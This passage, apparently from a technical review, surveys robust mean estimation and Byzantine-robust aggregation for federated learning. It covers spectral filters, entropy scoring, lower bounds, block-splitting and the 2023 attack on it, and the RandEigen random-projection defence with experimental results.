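With a hundred clients, a filter needs few rounds because each round sets at least one weight to zero. Under the assumptions of the earlier proof for ε = 0.1, the honest vectors together lose a weight of at most 0.054n, which is 5.4 here. The filter can therefore eliminate at most ten corrupted vectors and five honest ones, which takes at most 15 rounds.

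With many vectors, an adversary can force many more rounds by spreading its outliers over perpendicular directions. Suppose d = 1,000, ε = 0.1, and the initial distance check accepts any vector within √(d/ε) = 100 of the mean. The adversary chooses 100 axes and places 0.1% of the vectors on each, half at +100 and half at −100. Each group adds 0.001 × 100² = 10 to the variance along its axis, which exceeds a threshold of 9. If the groups differ slightly in size, the filter finds one axis per round and needs 100 rounds. The number of directions an adversary can use this way is proportional to d. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, point out that a filter may therefore need order d rounds, which take total time of order nd², up to logarithmic factors.

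Hopkins, Li and Zhang (2020), in *Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization*, prove that order d rounds are also enough. They treat the filter as a case of multiplicative weights, a standard method for repeated decisions. A player divides its weight among options, learns each option's loss and reduces each weight in proportion to the corresponding loss. A regret bound guarantees that the player's average loss over many rounds is not much higher than that of any fixed division of the weight.

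In the filter, the options are the received vectors and the losses are their scores. The player's loss in a round is the weighted average score, which is the largest variance Λ. The fixed division to compare it with puts equal weight on every honest vector and none on the corrupted ones. If no score exceeds ρ, and the eigenvectors are exact, the regret bound after T rounds gives

average Λ ≤ 1.5 × (average loss of the honest division) + 10ερ/T.

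The honest division has a low loss in every direction. Its loss is the honest variance, which is at most λ, plus the squared gap between the honest mean and the filter's current mean. By the same reasoning as in 2016, the squared gap is at most a small fraction of Λ plus a multiple of λ. The last term falls to λ after T = 10ερ/λ rounds, and the average Λ is then at most 60λ. In at least one round, Λ is no larger than this average, and the algorithm outputs that round's weighted mean.

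The dimension d enters this argument only through ρ, the squared length of the longest vectors that pass the distance check. Hopkins and colleagues bound ρ by 16dλ/ε, which gives T = 160d. With a hundred clients and a billion parameters, T is 160 billion rounds, so the simple count of 15 rounds is far more useful in that case.

Unlike the earlier filter, their version divides the scores by the fixed limit ρ instead of the largest current score, and after each round it adjusts the weights so that none exceeds 1/((1 − ε)n). It also works with a direction that has only 7/8 of the largest variance, so a short power iteration is enough to find one.

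The same framework covers ordinary gradient descent on the weights, with a weaker running-time bound of order n²d³/ε². Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, analyse four such reweighting methods, each computing one top eigenvector per step. For three of them, the optimisation part of the error after T steps falls as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. For the fourth, it falls as T^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many steps, but each step must also solve an optimisation problem involving the n by n matrix of inner products.

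### Handling many directions at once

Cheng and colleagues gave the first algorithm whose running time grows linearly in both n and d, up to logarithmic factors, with a bound of order nd/ε⁶. Like the slow ellipsoid method of 2016, it searches for weights that make the largest eigenvalue small, but it replaces the unknown mean μ with a guess ν and improves the guess.

The initial guess is the coordinate-wise median. For the current ν, the algorithm finds weights, none of them above about 1/((1 − ε)n), that nearly minimise the largest eigenvalue of

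Σᵢ wᵢ(xᵢ − ν)(xᵢ − ν)ᵀ.

If the honest variance is 1 in every direction, the smallest achievable value is about 1 + ‖ν − μ‖², because measuring variance from ν instead of μ adds the squared distance between them along the line joining them. If the value is close to 1, the weights are good and the algorithm outputs the weighted mean. If it is larger, ν is too far from μ, and the solver also produces a matrix certifying that no weights could do much better. The top eigenvector of this matrix lies within about 35 degrees of the line through ν and μ, and moving ν along this eigenvector reduces its distance to μ by at least a quarter.

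The coordinate-wise median is still a good enough starting point at a billion coordinates, where its error can reach 4,400. Ignoring constants, about 32 moves of this kind reduce that error to 0.5, after which the weighted mean gives the final accuracy. An extra factor of √d in the starting error adds only a number of moves proportional to log d.

The factor 1/ε⁶ comes from solving the packing semidefinite program that Cheng and colleagues use for each search. Such a program maximises the sum of non-negative weights while keeping a weighted sum of given matrices below a limit in every direction. Fast solvers exist, but this application needs a precision proportional to ε, and at that precision the solver's running time grows as 1/ε⁶. The method therefore improves on nd² only when d is greater than 1/ε⁶, which is a million coordinates at ε = 0.1 and a trillion at ε = 0.01.

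Dong and colleagues removed the dependence on ε and achieved order nd up to logarithmic factors. They keep the filter but change the scores. The score of a vector becomes

τᵢ = (xᵢ − m)ᵀU(xᵢ − m), where U = exp(αΣ)/trace(exp(αΣ)).

The matrix U has the same eigenvectors as the covariance matrix Σ of the received vectors. Its eigenvalues are positive and sum to 1, so they act as weights on the directions, and a direction with variance Λ gets a weight proportional to exp(αΛ). When α = 0, every direction gets the same weight and the score is the squared distance from the mean divided by d. As α grows, the weight concentrates on the top eigenvector and the score approaches the one used by the ordinary filter. Intermediate values of α spread the weight over many high-variance directions at once. U maximises α times the weighted average of the variances plus an entropy term, which is larger when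 the weights are more even. The name "quantum entropy" comes from physics.

In the example with outliers on 100 axes, the variance is 10.9 along those axes and 0.9 along the other 900. At α = 0.5, the 100 axes get a combined share of 94%, or 0.94% each. An outlier at distance 100 on any of them scores 0.0094 × 100² = 94, while an honest vector scores 1 on average. One round can therefore remove the outliers on all 100 axes. Scoring by distance alone would give the outlier 10 and an honest vector an average of 1.

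A single application of these scores is not enough in general, because removing some outliers leaves others prominent. Dong and colleagues therefore build each new U from the sum of the covariance matrices of the earlier rounds. Suppose the largest variance starts at Λ₀. Each round brings the average variance in the directions chosen by U down to at most Λ₀/3, or finds it already there. A regret bound for matrices then limits the largest variance after T rounds to

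(2/3 + (log d)/T)·Λ₀,

which is below ¾Λ₀ when T is 20·log d. Repeating this order log d times brings the largest variance down to a constant, so the total is of order (log d)² rounds.

Since U has d² entries, the algorithm never stores it. It applies the exponential to a few random vectors through a truncated power series, which requires only multiplications by the data, and estimates the scores from the resulting vectors. With a hundred clients, a server could instead compute exact entropy scores from the matrix B above, whose eigenvectors and eigenvalues determine the variance in every direction the data span.

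Dong and colleagues tested how well the scores find outliers, not how accurate the resulting mean is. They used synthetic data with 128 coordinates, word vectors with 100, and images with 1,024 pixels, some with artificial dead pixels. When a fifth of the data were outliers, entropy scores ranked outliers above honest points more reliably than the top eigenvector or plain distance, over a wide range of α. On the synthetic data, the advantage over the top eigenvector grew with the number of outlier directions. A fast approximate version handled 8,192 coordinates, far fewer than the number of parameters in a large model. For the real data, Dong and colleagues also rescaled the coordinates so that the variance of the honest points was roughly equal in every direction. This rescaling used a separate clean sample, which a server that sees only the clients' updates may not have.

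Depersin and Lecué (2019), in *Robust subgaussian estimation of a mean vector in nearly linear time*, reached a similar running time. Their algorithm first splits the n vectors into K random groups and averages the vectors within each group. It then starts from the coordinate-wise median of these averages and improves it in at most log d steps, using a semidefinite program like that of Cheng and colleagues. The running time is of order nd + uKd up to logarithmic factors, where u controls the solver's chance of failure. For a fixed failure probability, u can be 1, and the time is then of order nd for any ε, again up to logarithmic factors.

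Averaging vectors in groups removes the factor 1/ε⁶ because the solver then works with the fraction of corrupted groups instead of the fraction of corrupted vectors. Suppose one vector in 10,000 is corrupted. In groups of 100, at most one group in a hundred contains a corrupted vector, so the solver needs only the precision for ε = 0.01. Its error is about √0.01 = 0.1 standard deviations of a group average. Averaging 100 vectors divides the standard deviation by ten, so this is 0.01 standard deviations of a single vector, which equals √ε for the original ε of 0.0001. Grouping therefore loses at most a constant factor in accuracy. As with the coordinate-wise median of means, grouping can't help when a tenth of the vectors are corrupted.

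The error of Depersin and Lecué's estimator is of order √(trace(Σ)/n) + √(operator norm × K/n), so d affects it only through the trace. They did not try to make the constants small. The theorem requires at least 300 groups for every corrupted vector, so it covers ε only up to 1/300 and does not apply to a server with one corrupted client among a hundred. The failure probability includes the term exp(−K/180,000), which falls below 5% only with about 540,000 groups.

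The next table gives the time bounds at n = d = 1 million, omitting constants and all logarithmic factors except log(1/ε). The entropy methods also require ε to be below a small constant that their theorems don't specify.

| Method | Time bound | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, one direction per round | nd² | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁸ |
| Cheng and colleagues | nd/ε⁶ | 10¹⁸ | 10³⁰ |
| Dong and colleagues | nd | 10¹² | 10¹² |
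| Depersin and Lecué, u = 1 | nd + Kd | not covered | 10¹² |
| Hopkins and colleagues, entropy version | nd·log(1/ε) | 2 × 10¹² | 7 × 10¹² |

For a hundred clients, these improvements matter little. At a billion coordinates, (log d)² alone is about 430, whereas the simple filter needs at most 15 rounds, and the inner products reduce each round to almost no computation. Dong and colleagues also considered the solvers for the semidefinite programs not yet practical.

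### Accuracy that fast algorithms may be unable to reach

Faster filters left the error guarantees of 2016 essentially unchanged, and evidence suggests that polynomial-time algorithms cannot improve some of them. Some of this evidence concerns statistical query algorithms. Such an algorithm has no access to individual vectors and receives only approximate averages of bounded functions over the data's distribution. Many standard techniques fit this model, including spectral methods and moment-based estimates, and researchers can prove limits on statistical query algorithms without relying on unproven assumptions.

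In *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016) consider Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction and an adversary who can remove honest data as well as add false data. They show that the filter's error, of order ε√log(1/ε), is essentially the best that a polynomial-time statistical query algorithm can achieve, whereas the Tukey median reaches order ε. They also give a slower algorithm that reaches order ε by filtering on higher moments, and its running time nearly matches their lower bound. The gap in accuracy is small, since the factor √log(1/ε) is 1.5 at ε = 0.1 and 2.6 at ε = 0.001.

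The gap is larger when the server does not know the covariance matrix. Suppose it knows only that the honest variance is at most 1 in every direction. Along one hidden direction, the honest variance is actually 0.5. The adversary, with a tenth of the vectors, places its outliers at a single position along that direction, chosen so that the variance of all the vectors is exactly 1 there, as it is everywhere else. By the variance formula from 2016, the shift s of the mean satisfies

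0.9 × 0.5 + 9s² = 1,

so s = 0.25. The covariance matrix of the received vectors shows nothing unusual. If the server knew that the honest variance was 1, the same equation would allow only s = 0.11. At ε = 0.01 the two shifts are 0.071 and 0.010. The first shrinks as √ε and the second as ε.

A histogram along the hidden direction would reveal this attack, since the outliers make the data lopsided, but the server isn't given that direction. Third moments, which measure lopsidedness, form a table of d³ numbers, and finding the most lopsided direction from that table is a hard problem in general. A more careful adversary can also make the third and several higher moments match those of a Gaussian. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart base their lower bounds on this kind of moment matching.

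When the covariance matrix is unknown, filters and related reweighting methods have an error of order √ε times the square root of the covariance's operator norm, even if the honest data have tails light enough to allow a smaller error in principle. Oliveira and colleagues report that statistical query lower bounds suggest no efficient algorithm of that type can do better with fewer than about d² vectors, which for a billion parameters means 10¹⁸ clients. This is consistent with the 2016 method for Gaussians with unknown covariance, which was more accurate but needed on the order of d²/ε² vectors.

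Hopkins and Li, cited by Oliveira and colleagues, gave evidence that does not depend on the query model. They used worst-case complexity theory to argue that improving on √ε may be intractable even for distributions with bounded higher moments. In arguments of this type, a fast and more accurate estimator would also yield a fast algorithm for another problem that researchers believe has none. This is weaker than a proof, because the other problem might turn out to be easy.

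Neither barrier concerns the factor √d, which the 2016 filters already remove in polynomial time. Going from √ε to ε would reduce the error by a factor of about 3 at ε = 0.1 and 10 at ε = 0.01, while √d is about 31,600 at a billion coordinates. If the server has only a bound on the honest variance, no algorithm can achieve error below order √ε, so a fast algorithm loses at most a constant factor in accuracy.

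## 2020 to 2024: filters applied to model updates, and the cost of splitting them into blocks

Su and Xu's 2018 analysis assumed that the server can read every client's gradient and that all clients draw their data from the same distribution. Federated learning often violates both assumptions. Some systems hide individual updates from the server because updates can reveal private data, and one client's data may differ greatly from another's. From 2020, researchers adapted filters to these conditions and ran them on neural networks, whose updates had far more coordinates than the vectors in the 2017 experiments.

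### Filtering sums when the server cannot see the vectors

Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that Bonawitz and colleagues proposed in 2017, lets the server learn only the sum of the clients' updates. For every coordinate, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its value and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C hold the values 4, 7 and 1, and the shared numbers are 50 for A and B, 20 for A and C, and 30 for B and C. A sends 4 + 50 + 20 = 74, B sends 7 − 50 + 30 = −13, and C sends 1 − 20 − 30 = −49. The server adds these and gets 12, the correct sum. Real protocols do the arithmetic modulo a fixed number, so each masked value looks uniformly random.

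A filter has to score every vector separately, which a single sum does not allow, so the server is left with the ordinary mean.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Bidirectional Protection in Federated Learning*, proposed a compromise called F2ED-Learning. The server divides the n clients at random into p groups, and each group runs secure aggregation separately. The server then applies a spectral filter to the p group averages. Each update stays hidden among the n/p updates in its group.

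One corrupted client can spoil its group's average. With n clients in p groups, the worst case is that the εn corrupted clients all fall in different groups, which raises the corrupted fraction of the filter's inputs from ε to εn/p. The experiments with grouping used 25 groups of four clients, and ten of the 100 clients were corrupted. The fraction therefore rose from 0.1 to as much as 0.4, or about 0.35 on average with random groups.

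Grouping clients does not increase the order of the filter's bias, but it reduces the number of corrupted clients the server can tolerate. With g clients in a group, the corrupted fraction rises by a factor of up to g, but averaging divides the honest standard deviation σ by √g, so the bias is still of order √(εg)·σ/√g = σ√ε. Wang and colleagues prove their guarantee only for 12εn < p, so 25 groups can cover at most two corrupted clients. Covering ten would take more than 120 groups, which is more than there were clients.

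The protocol still did well in tests that this guarantee doesn't cover. On images of handwritten digits, it reached 94.9% and 95.4% accuracy under two attacks meant to lower accuracy, compared with 95.4% for grouped averaging without an attack. However, these attacks were designed against Krum and the trimmed mean. Wang and colleagues expected an attack on the filter to be hard to design, and left it to future work.

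They also argue that grouping helps when clients have different data, because averages over large groups tend towards the same Gaussian distribution. In a test where each client held only three of the ten digits, grouping raised the filter's accuracy under the attack on Krum from 81.0% to 93.0%. This is weak support for the argument, because with grouping the same attack failed against every aggregator they tried. They explain that failure by saying that averaging a corrupted update with others weakens it.

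### The rates, term by term

Zhu and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, worked out how accurately a model can be trained with a filter. As in Yin and colleagues' analysis, each of n clients holds k examples, all drawn from one distribution, N = nk is the total, and the loss is strongly convex. Zhu and colleagues assume only that the gradient of a single example has variance at most σ² in every direction, whereas Yin and colleagues needed bounded skewness or light tails. The table gives the distance between the learned and best parameters for σ = 1, omitting constants and most logarithms.

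| Rule | Error from corruption | Sampling error | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean | √(εd/k) | d/√N | 1/2 |
| Filter, first threshold | √(ε/k) | d/√N | 1/2 |
| Filter, second threshold | √(ε/k) | √(d·log d/N) | well below 1/2 |
| Filter on group averages | √(ε/k) | √(d/N) | well below 1/2 |
| Lower bound for any rule | √(ε/k) | √(d/N) | 1/2 |

The filter removes the factor √d from the corruption term. With a million parameters, 10,000 examples per client and ε = 0.1, that term is 3.2 for the coordinate-wise rules and 0.0032 for the filter. The table understates the median's worst-case error because, if only the variance is bounded, skewed gradients can make the median wrong by order 1/√k in every coordinate even when no client is corrupted.

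The sampling terms differ because the bounds depend differently on the failure probability δ. As in Yin and colleagues' proof, the bound must hold on a grid of roughly eᵈ parameter settings, so δ at each setting can be only about e⁻ᵈ, which makes log(1/δ) about d. The filter's first threshold allows for a sampling error of order √(d·log(1/δ)/N), which becomes d/√N. Averaging clients in groups before filtering gives √((d + log(1/δ))/N), which becomes √(2d/N). F2ED-Learning introduced grouping for privacy, but it also improves the rate.

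With a hundred clients, sampling error again hides most of the filter's advantage. In the same example, the sampling error is at least 1, about 300 times the filter's corruption term and about a third of the 3.2 for the coordinate-wise rules.

Zhu and colleagues also tested these rules on two image datasets, with 20 of the 100 clients corrupted. The filter and Hopkins and colleagues' regret-based version performed well under all five attacks, while every other existing rule failed under at least one. The variants that first average clients in groups have the best rate in the table but did worse than the plain filters. The researchers suspect that the variants' low breakdown point is the reason. This is plausible, because with groups of two, 20 corrupted clients can corrupt up to 20 of the 50 averages, and on average corrupt about 18.

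In all of these runs, Zhu and colleagues split the parameters into intervals of 1,000 and filtered each interval separately, because they considered that finding the largest variance of the full model would take too much computation. The rates in the table are for whole vectors, so they do not describe the tested program.

### When honest clients disagree

Data and Diggavi (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data*, drop the assumption that all clients' data come from one distribution. They assume only that each client's gradient, computed on all of its data, lies within κ of the average gradient over all clients. In each round, a client estimates its gradient from a random batch of b examples, which adds noise with expected squared length at most σ²/b. Thus σ² bounds the total variance over all coordinates, not the variance in one direction.

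The honest vectors now scatter for two reasons, and the covariance matrix Σ includes both. Data and Diggavi prove that, with high probability, a large subset of the honest vectors has variance in every direction of at most order

(σ²/b)·(1 + d/n) + κ².

The filter's bias is of order √ε times the square root of this sum. Clients can shrink the first term with larger batches. With a hundred clients and a billion parameters, however, d/n is ten million, and batches would have to grow by about that factor to cancel it. Batch size does not affect κ², so the guarantee cannot fall below order κ√ε even if every client uses all of its data.

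No aggregator can avoid some error floor of this kind. Suppose 90 of 100 clients send the zero vector and ten send the same vector of length 1. The correct average has length 0.1 if all the clients are honest, and is zero if the ten are corrupted. The server receives the same vectors in both cases, so its output must be wrong by at least 0.05 in one of them. Here κ is 0.9, and in general this argument gives a floor of order εκ. The filter's guarantee of κ√ε is higher, so the example doesn't rule out a better method.

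The disagreement κ can grow with the number of parameters, d. Even clients that draw from the same distribution have different gradients, because each has a limited number of examples, k. Data and Diggavi show that this sampling variation adds a term of order d·log(kd)/k to κ². With a million parameters and 10,000 examples per client, this term is about 2,300, ignoring constants. Each client would need more than d·log d examples before the real differences between clients dominated.

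However, κ measures the full length of a difference in updates, while a filter responds only to the variance in one direction. If clients' updates differ in many unrelated directions, the largest variance in any one direction is well below κ², so the bound is loose. The bound is tighter when a minority of clients share the same unusual kind of data, because their updates then differ from the rest in the same direction.

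The guarantee also requires many clients. Data and Diggavi add a margin ε′ to the corrupted fraction, with ε + ε′ at most 1/4, and bound the probability of failure over T rounds by T·exp(−ε′²(1 − ε)n/16). At ε = 0.1 and ε′ = 0.15, the bound for a single round is 0.88 with 100 clients, which is too high to be useful, and about three in a million with 10,000 clients. This source of failure disappears if clients compute gradients on all of their data.

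### Two shortcuts for long vectors

A server can save work by looking at only some of the coordinates. Data and Diggavi analyse a version in which each client sends only a random selection of them. If the number of coordinates sent is at least the number of honest clients, the convergence rate and final error stay the same up to constant factors. With about a hundred honest clients, each client could in principle send about a hundred numbers out of a billion. This probably works because their error bound already includes the term d/n, which is large enough to cover the extra noise. But that term also makes the bound weak when there are few clients.

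In 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr introduced Divide-and-Conquer, which applies random selection at the server instead. The clients send full updates. The server picks a random subset of coordinates, finds the direction of largest variance within that subset, and scores each client by the squared distance of its update from the mean along that direction. It then discards the clients with the highest scores and averages the full updates of the others.

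Suppose the server samples 10,000 of a billion coordinates and has 100 clients with isotropic honest updates. If corrupted clients shift every coordinate by a similar amount, the sample is nearly as informative as the whole vector. The variance added by the shift and the random fluctuation among honest updates both shrink in proportion to the number of coordinates, so their ratio hardly changes. A shift confined to 1,000 coordinates would probably be missed, because the sample has only about a 1% chance of including any of them. *SpectralKrum* (2025), a paper on a related defence, notes that methods of this type are also vulnerable to an adversary who knows which subspace the server examines and can send updates that look normal within it.

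Block-splitting uses every coordinate. The server cuts each update into blocks, usually of 1,000 coordinates, runs a complete filter on each block and joins the results. The covariance matrix of one block has a million entries and takes 4 megabytes, compared with 4 exabytes for the full matrix of a billion-parameter model. Block-splitting makes a separate decision about each client in every block, whereas Divide-and-Conquer makes only one per client, so the server may accept a client's numbers in one block and reject them in the next.

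Wang and colleagues had already described the trade-off in 2020. They say that cutting the vectors into c sections reduces the time per round from order nd² to nd²/c but raises the error from σ√ε to σ√(εc). They suggest c = √d and give the resulting time as order nd, but their formula gives nd^1.5. Reaching order nd would require c = d, which puts one coordinate in each section and makes the method a coordinate-wise rule.

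### What block-splitting loses

Suppose a filter's bias can reach B in a single block. If this happens in all c blocks, the total bias is

√(B² + B² + … + B²) = B√c.

Under bounded variance, B is of order σ√ε, so the total bias is of order σ√(εc). With blocks of 1,000 coordinates, c = d/1,000, so the total bias is of order σ√(εd/1,000). This still grows as √d, but it is smaller than the bias of a coordinate-wise rule by a constant factor of √1,000, or about 32.

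Splitting a billion parameters into blocks of 1,000 gives a million blocks. At ε = 0.1 and σ = 1, a bias of √0.1 ≈ 0.32 in each block produces a total bias of √0.1 × √1,000,000 ≈ 316 in Euclidean norm. The next table assumes isotropic honest vectors and unlimited clients, and ignores constants.

| Number of coordinates d | Filter on the whole vector, √ε | Filter on blocks of 1,000, √(εc) | Coordinate-wise trimmed mean, √(εd) |
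|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 10 |
| 1 million | 0.32 | 10 | 316 |
| 1 billion | 0.32 | 316 | 10,000 |

The variance inequality from 2016 shows why a filter on the whole vector would detect such a shift. Moving the mean by s adds about s²/ε to the variance in that direction, so a shift of 316 in the whole vector adds about 316²/0.1, or one million. Splitting the vector into a million blocks, each tested separately, leaves a shift of about 0.32 in each block. That adds only about 1 to the variance, which is too little to exceed a threshold such as 9.

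The loss is smaller when the honest variance is concentrated in a few directions. Let σⱼ² be the largest honest variance in any direction within block j. If the server sets a suitable threshold for each block, the total bias is of order √(ε·(σ₁² + … + σ_c²)). Each σⱼ² is at most the sum of the coordinate variances in its block, so their sum is at most the trace of Σ. Without blocks, the bias is of order √ε times the square root of the operator norm of Σ. Splitting therefore multiplies the bias by at most the square root of the effective rank. For an effective rank of 100, the factor is at most 10 instead of 1,000. The server can lose this advantage if it uses the most variable block's threshold for every block.

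Having few clients also limits the loss from splitting. A hundred vectors vary in at most 99 directions around their mean, so the effective rank of their sample covariance is at most 99. If the thresholds are fitted to the honest vectors received, splitting therefore increases the bias bound by a factor of at most about 10.

The increase is even smaller for isotropic vectors. Random fluctuation among 100 honest vectors raises the largest variance from 1 to about 17 in a block of 1,000 coordinates, and to about 10 million in a whole vector of a billion. If ε = 0.1 and the thresholds are set at those levels, the bias can reach about 1.3 per block, or 1,300 in total, compared with 1,000 for the unsplit filter. With 10,000 clients, splitting increases the bias by a factor of about 4. The full factor of 1,000 appears only when clients far outnumber the billion parameters.

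### The 2023 attack and the claim of a computational bottleneck

Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023) proved in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* that an adversary can cause this loss. The worst-case bias of a filter that works on blocks of fixed size is at least of order √(εd) times the square root of the operator norm. This lower bound matches the known upper bound up to constants and logarithms, so a better analysis of block-splitting could not remove the √d.

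Experiments with the attack used 100 clients, ε = 0.2, blocks of 1,000, and image-recognition networks with 320,000 to 1.7 million parameters. In several settings, the attack reduced accuracy from over 80% to below 10%, while earlier attacks had lowered it by less than five percentage points under the same conditions. The measured bias grew as √d and closely followed the theoretical prediction.

Choudhary and colleagues used the same number of clients, corrupted fraction and block length as Zhu and colleagues, whose filters had withstood five attacks, none of them designed to exploit the blocks. The new result shows that filters on blocks are vulnerable. It is much weaker evidence about filters on whole vectors, which the experiments did not include.

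Choudhary and colleagues argue that servers have little choice but to split model updates into blocks, because finding the direction of largest variance is a computational bottleneck "fundamental to the problem of robust aggregation in general". They support this with a reduction showing that, for a certain family of inputs, any aggregator with dimension-independent bias can be used to find that direction, with little more extra work than reading the data. Such an aggregator therefore cannot be much faster than the best method for finding the direction of largest variance.

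Choudhary and colleagues base their claim that finding the direction is slow on the order d³ steps needed to decompose a d by d covariance matrix, since the reduction does not show it. They report that the decomposition takes about 150 seconds for 10,000 coordinates on one processor core. If the time grows as d³, a billion coordinates would take nearly five billion years.

But a server does not have to build that matrix. According to the paper, finding an approximate direction takes the smaller of n²d and d³ operations, up to logarithmic factors. With 100 clients and a billion parameters, n²d is 10¹³ and d³ is 10²⁷. Computing all the inner products between clients also takes n²d operations, or about a second on the hardware assumed earlier. For the largest network in the experiments, n²d is 1.7 × 10¹⁰, which would take about two thousandths of a second, so the unsplit filter would have been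 practical there.

Data and Diggavi had already published a suitable bound in 2020. By their analysis, a complete run of their filter takes time of order n²d times the smaller of n and d. For 100 clients and a billion parameters, that is 10¹⁵ steps, or 100 seconds on the same hardware, without splitting the updates into blocks.

The claim is somewhat stronger when there are many vectors. With a million clients and a billion parameters, n²d is 10²¹ operations, which would take about three years. Power iteration would still need only about 200 seconds of computing per step, because its computing time grows with nd. Storing the 4 petabytes of updates would probably be harder than the computation.

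Choudhary and colleagues also considered the near-linear algorithms of 2018 and 2019. They objected that Cheng and colleagues' method needs a solver that does not exist for large d, and that the analysis of Dong and colleagues' method requires knowing the number of corrupted directions. The ordinary filter requires neither the solver nor this number.

In their conclusion, they narrow the claim to deterministic aggregators that must work on every feasible distribution, and they suggest randomised defences for future work. In 2025, researchers tried one that replaces the blocks with random projections.

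## 2025: random projection in place of blocks

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) introduced RandEigen, a filter that replaces each long update vector with one or two thousand random combinations of all its coordinates, instead of cutting it into blocks, and looks for outliers in the results. Two of the paper's four authors had also worked on the 2023 attack against blocks.

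### The algorithm

The server supplies the n vectors and the corrupted fraction ε. RandEigen then takes these steps:

1. Set k = log(d)/0.1², or 100·log d, with natural logarithms. Fill a d by k matrix with independent Gaussian random numbers of variance 1/k.
2. Multiply each vector by this matrix, which gives a short vector of k numbers.
3. Find the direction v of largest variance among the short vectors by power iteration.
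4. Stop if the largest variance differs from the previous round's by less than one part in 100,000, or if at most (1 − 5ε)n vectors remain.
5. Otherwise, measure each short vector's distance from their mean along v. Remove each vector with probability equal to its distance divided by the largest distance.
6. Return to step 3, for at most 2εn rounds in total.

The output is the average of the original, full-length vectors that remain. The short vectors have 1,248 numbers when d is 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) and about 2,070 when d is one billion.

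Step 5 removes more honest vectors than the 2018 filter did, because it uses distances instead of squared distances. In the 2016 example with d = 100, the outliers are at distance 9 from the overall mean along v, and the honest vectors are at an average distance of about 1.17. Without projection, RandEigen's rule would remove all the outliers in the first round, along with about 13% of the honest vectors. With squared distances, it would remove only 2.5% of the honest vectors.

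### What random projection preserves

RandEigen's projection works like the random sketch described earlier, but uses Gaussian numbers instead of random signs. It preserves a vector's squared length on average, with a typical error of about 3% for k = 2,070, regardless of d.

The same holds for the difference between two vectors, so the projection also approximately preserves their distance. It approximately preserves inner products too, with errors proportional to the vectors' lengths, because x·y = (‖x + y‖² − ‖x − y‖²)/4. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984 guarantees that all the distances among n vectors can be approximately preserved if k is a large enough multiple of log n. With a hundred clients, k therefore does not have to grow with d.

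A filter also needs the largest variance in any direction, which random projection does not always preserve. Suppose the honest vectors are isotropic with variance 1, so their total variance is d. Projection keeps the total about the same but spreads it over only k directions, so each has variance d/k. For a billion coordinates this is about 483,000, so a filter can easily miss an outlier that it would detect if the variance were still 1.

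The size of this effect depends on the effective rank r of the honest vectors' covariance. By a standard bound for Gaussian random matrices, projection multiplies the largest honest standard deviation by at most about 1 + √(r/k). With k = 2,070, this bound is about 1.2 if r is 100 and about 700 if r is a billion.

The next table applies this to isotropic honest vectors with d = 1 billion, ε = 0.1 and variance 1. For each kind of filter, it gives, up to constants, √ε times the largest honest standard deviation the filter encounters, summed over blocks if the filter uses them.

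| Clients n | Filter on the whole vector | Filter on blocks of 1,000 | Filter after projection to 2,070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1,200 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 420 | 320 |
| Unlimited | 0.32 | 316 | 220 |

On isotropic data, random projection is only slightly better than blocks, and its bias still grows almost as fast as √d when there are many clients. Its advantage is clearer when the honest variance lies in a few directions. At an effective rank of 100, block-splitting can multiply the bias by up to 10, compared with 1.2 for projection. A sample of 100 vectors never has an effective rank above 99, so projection increases the bias only slightly in rounds of that size.

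### Stopping without a threshold

A threshold filter needs a bound on the variance of honest updates, but Lee and colleagues point out that a server rarely has clean updates from which to estimate one. An adversary can also exploit a fixed threshold by placing its vectors just below it.

RandEigen instead compares the largest variance with its value in the previous round. Removing harmful outliers should lower this variance, which should level off once they are gone. The server still needs ε because the other two limits depend on it.

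With few clients, this comparison may rarely end the run. Every round removes at least the vector farthest along v. Among 100 vectors, removing one usually changes the largest variance by a percent or more, about a thousand times the tolerance. The algorithm then runs until it reaches another limit. At ε = 0.2, (1 − 5ε)n is zero, so the only other limit is 40 rounds.

RandEigen may therefore discard many honest vectors when nobody attacks, unlike a filter with a suitable threshold.

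### The experiments

Lee and colleagues tested image classifiers and a language model. For the images, 100 clients trained small networks of about 2¹⁸ parameters for 100 rounds, on handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Each result is an average of five runs. For language, 20 clients fine-tuned BERT, the largest model tested at about 2²⁷ (134 million) parameters, for 20 rounds to classify the sentiment of sentences.

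The table compares test accuracy without an attack and under the 2023 attack, with a fifth of the clients corrupted.

| Data | Attack | RandEigen | Filter on blocks of 1,000 | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 94.5% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | none | 81.1% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| Sentiment, BERT | none | 92.5% | 92.9% | 94.5% |
| MNIST | 2023 attack | 93.4% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
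| Fashion-MNIST | 2023 attack | 76.8% | 10.1% | 8.8% |
| Sentiment, BERT | 2023 attack | 92.7% | 43.7% | 44.8% |

Under the attack, the filter on blocks did no better than the ordinary mean. On the ten-class image datasets, both did about as well as random guessing. RandEigen lost about one point on MNIST and four on Fashion-MNIST. Without an attack, it trailed the mean by at most 2.0 points, on BERT.

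RandEigen and the block filters mostly performed similarly against older attacks. The clearest exception was an attack that tries to cause particular misclassifications, which succeeded every time against the mean, in 30% of cases against one block filter, and in 10% against RandEigen and the other block filter. RandEigen also worked when the adversary poisoned training examples instead of sending false gradients. On MNIST, it reduced the success rate of one such attack from 87% to 4% and of another from 93% to 3%. Lee and colleagues report similar results up to ε = 0.33, above which the defence failed.

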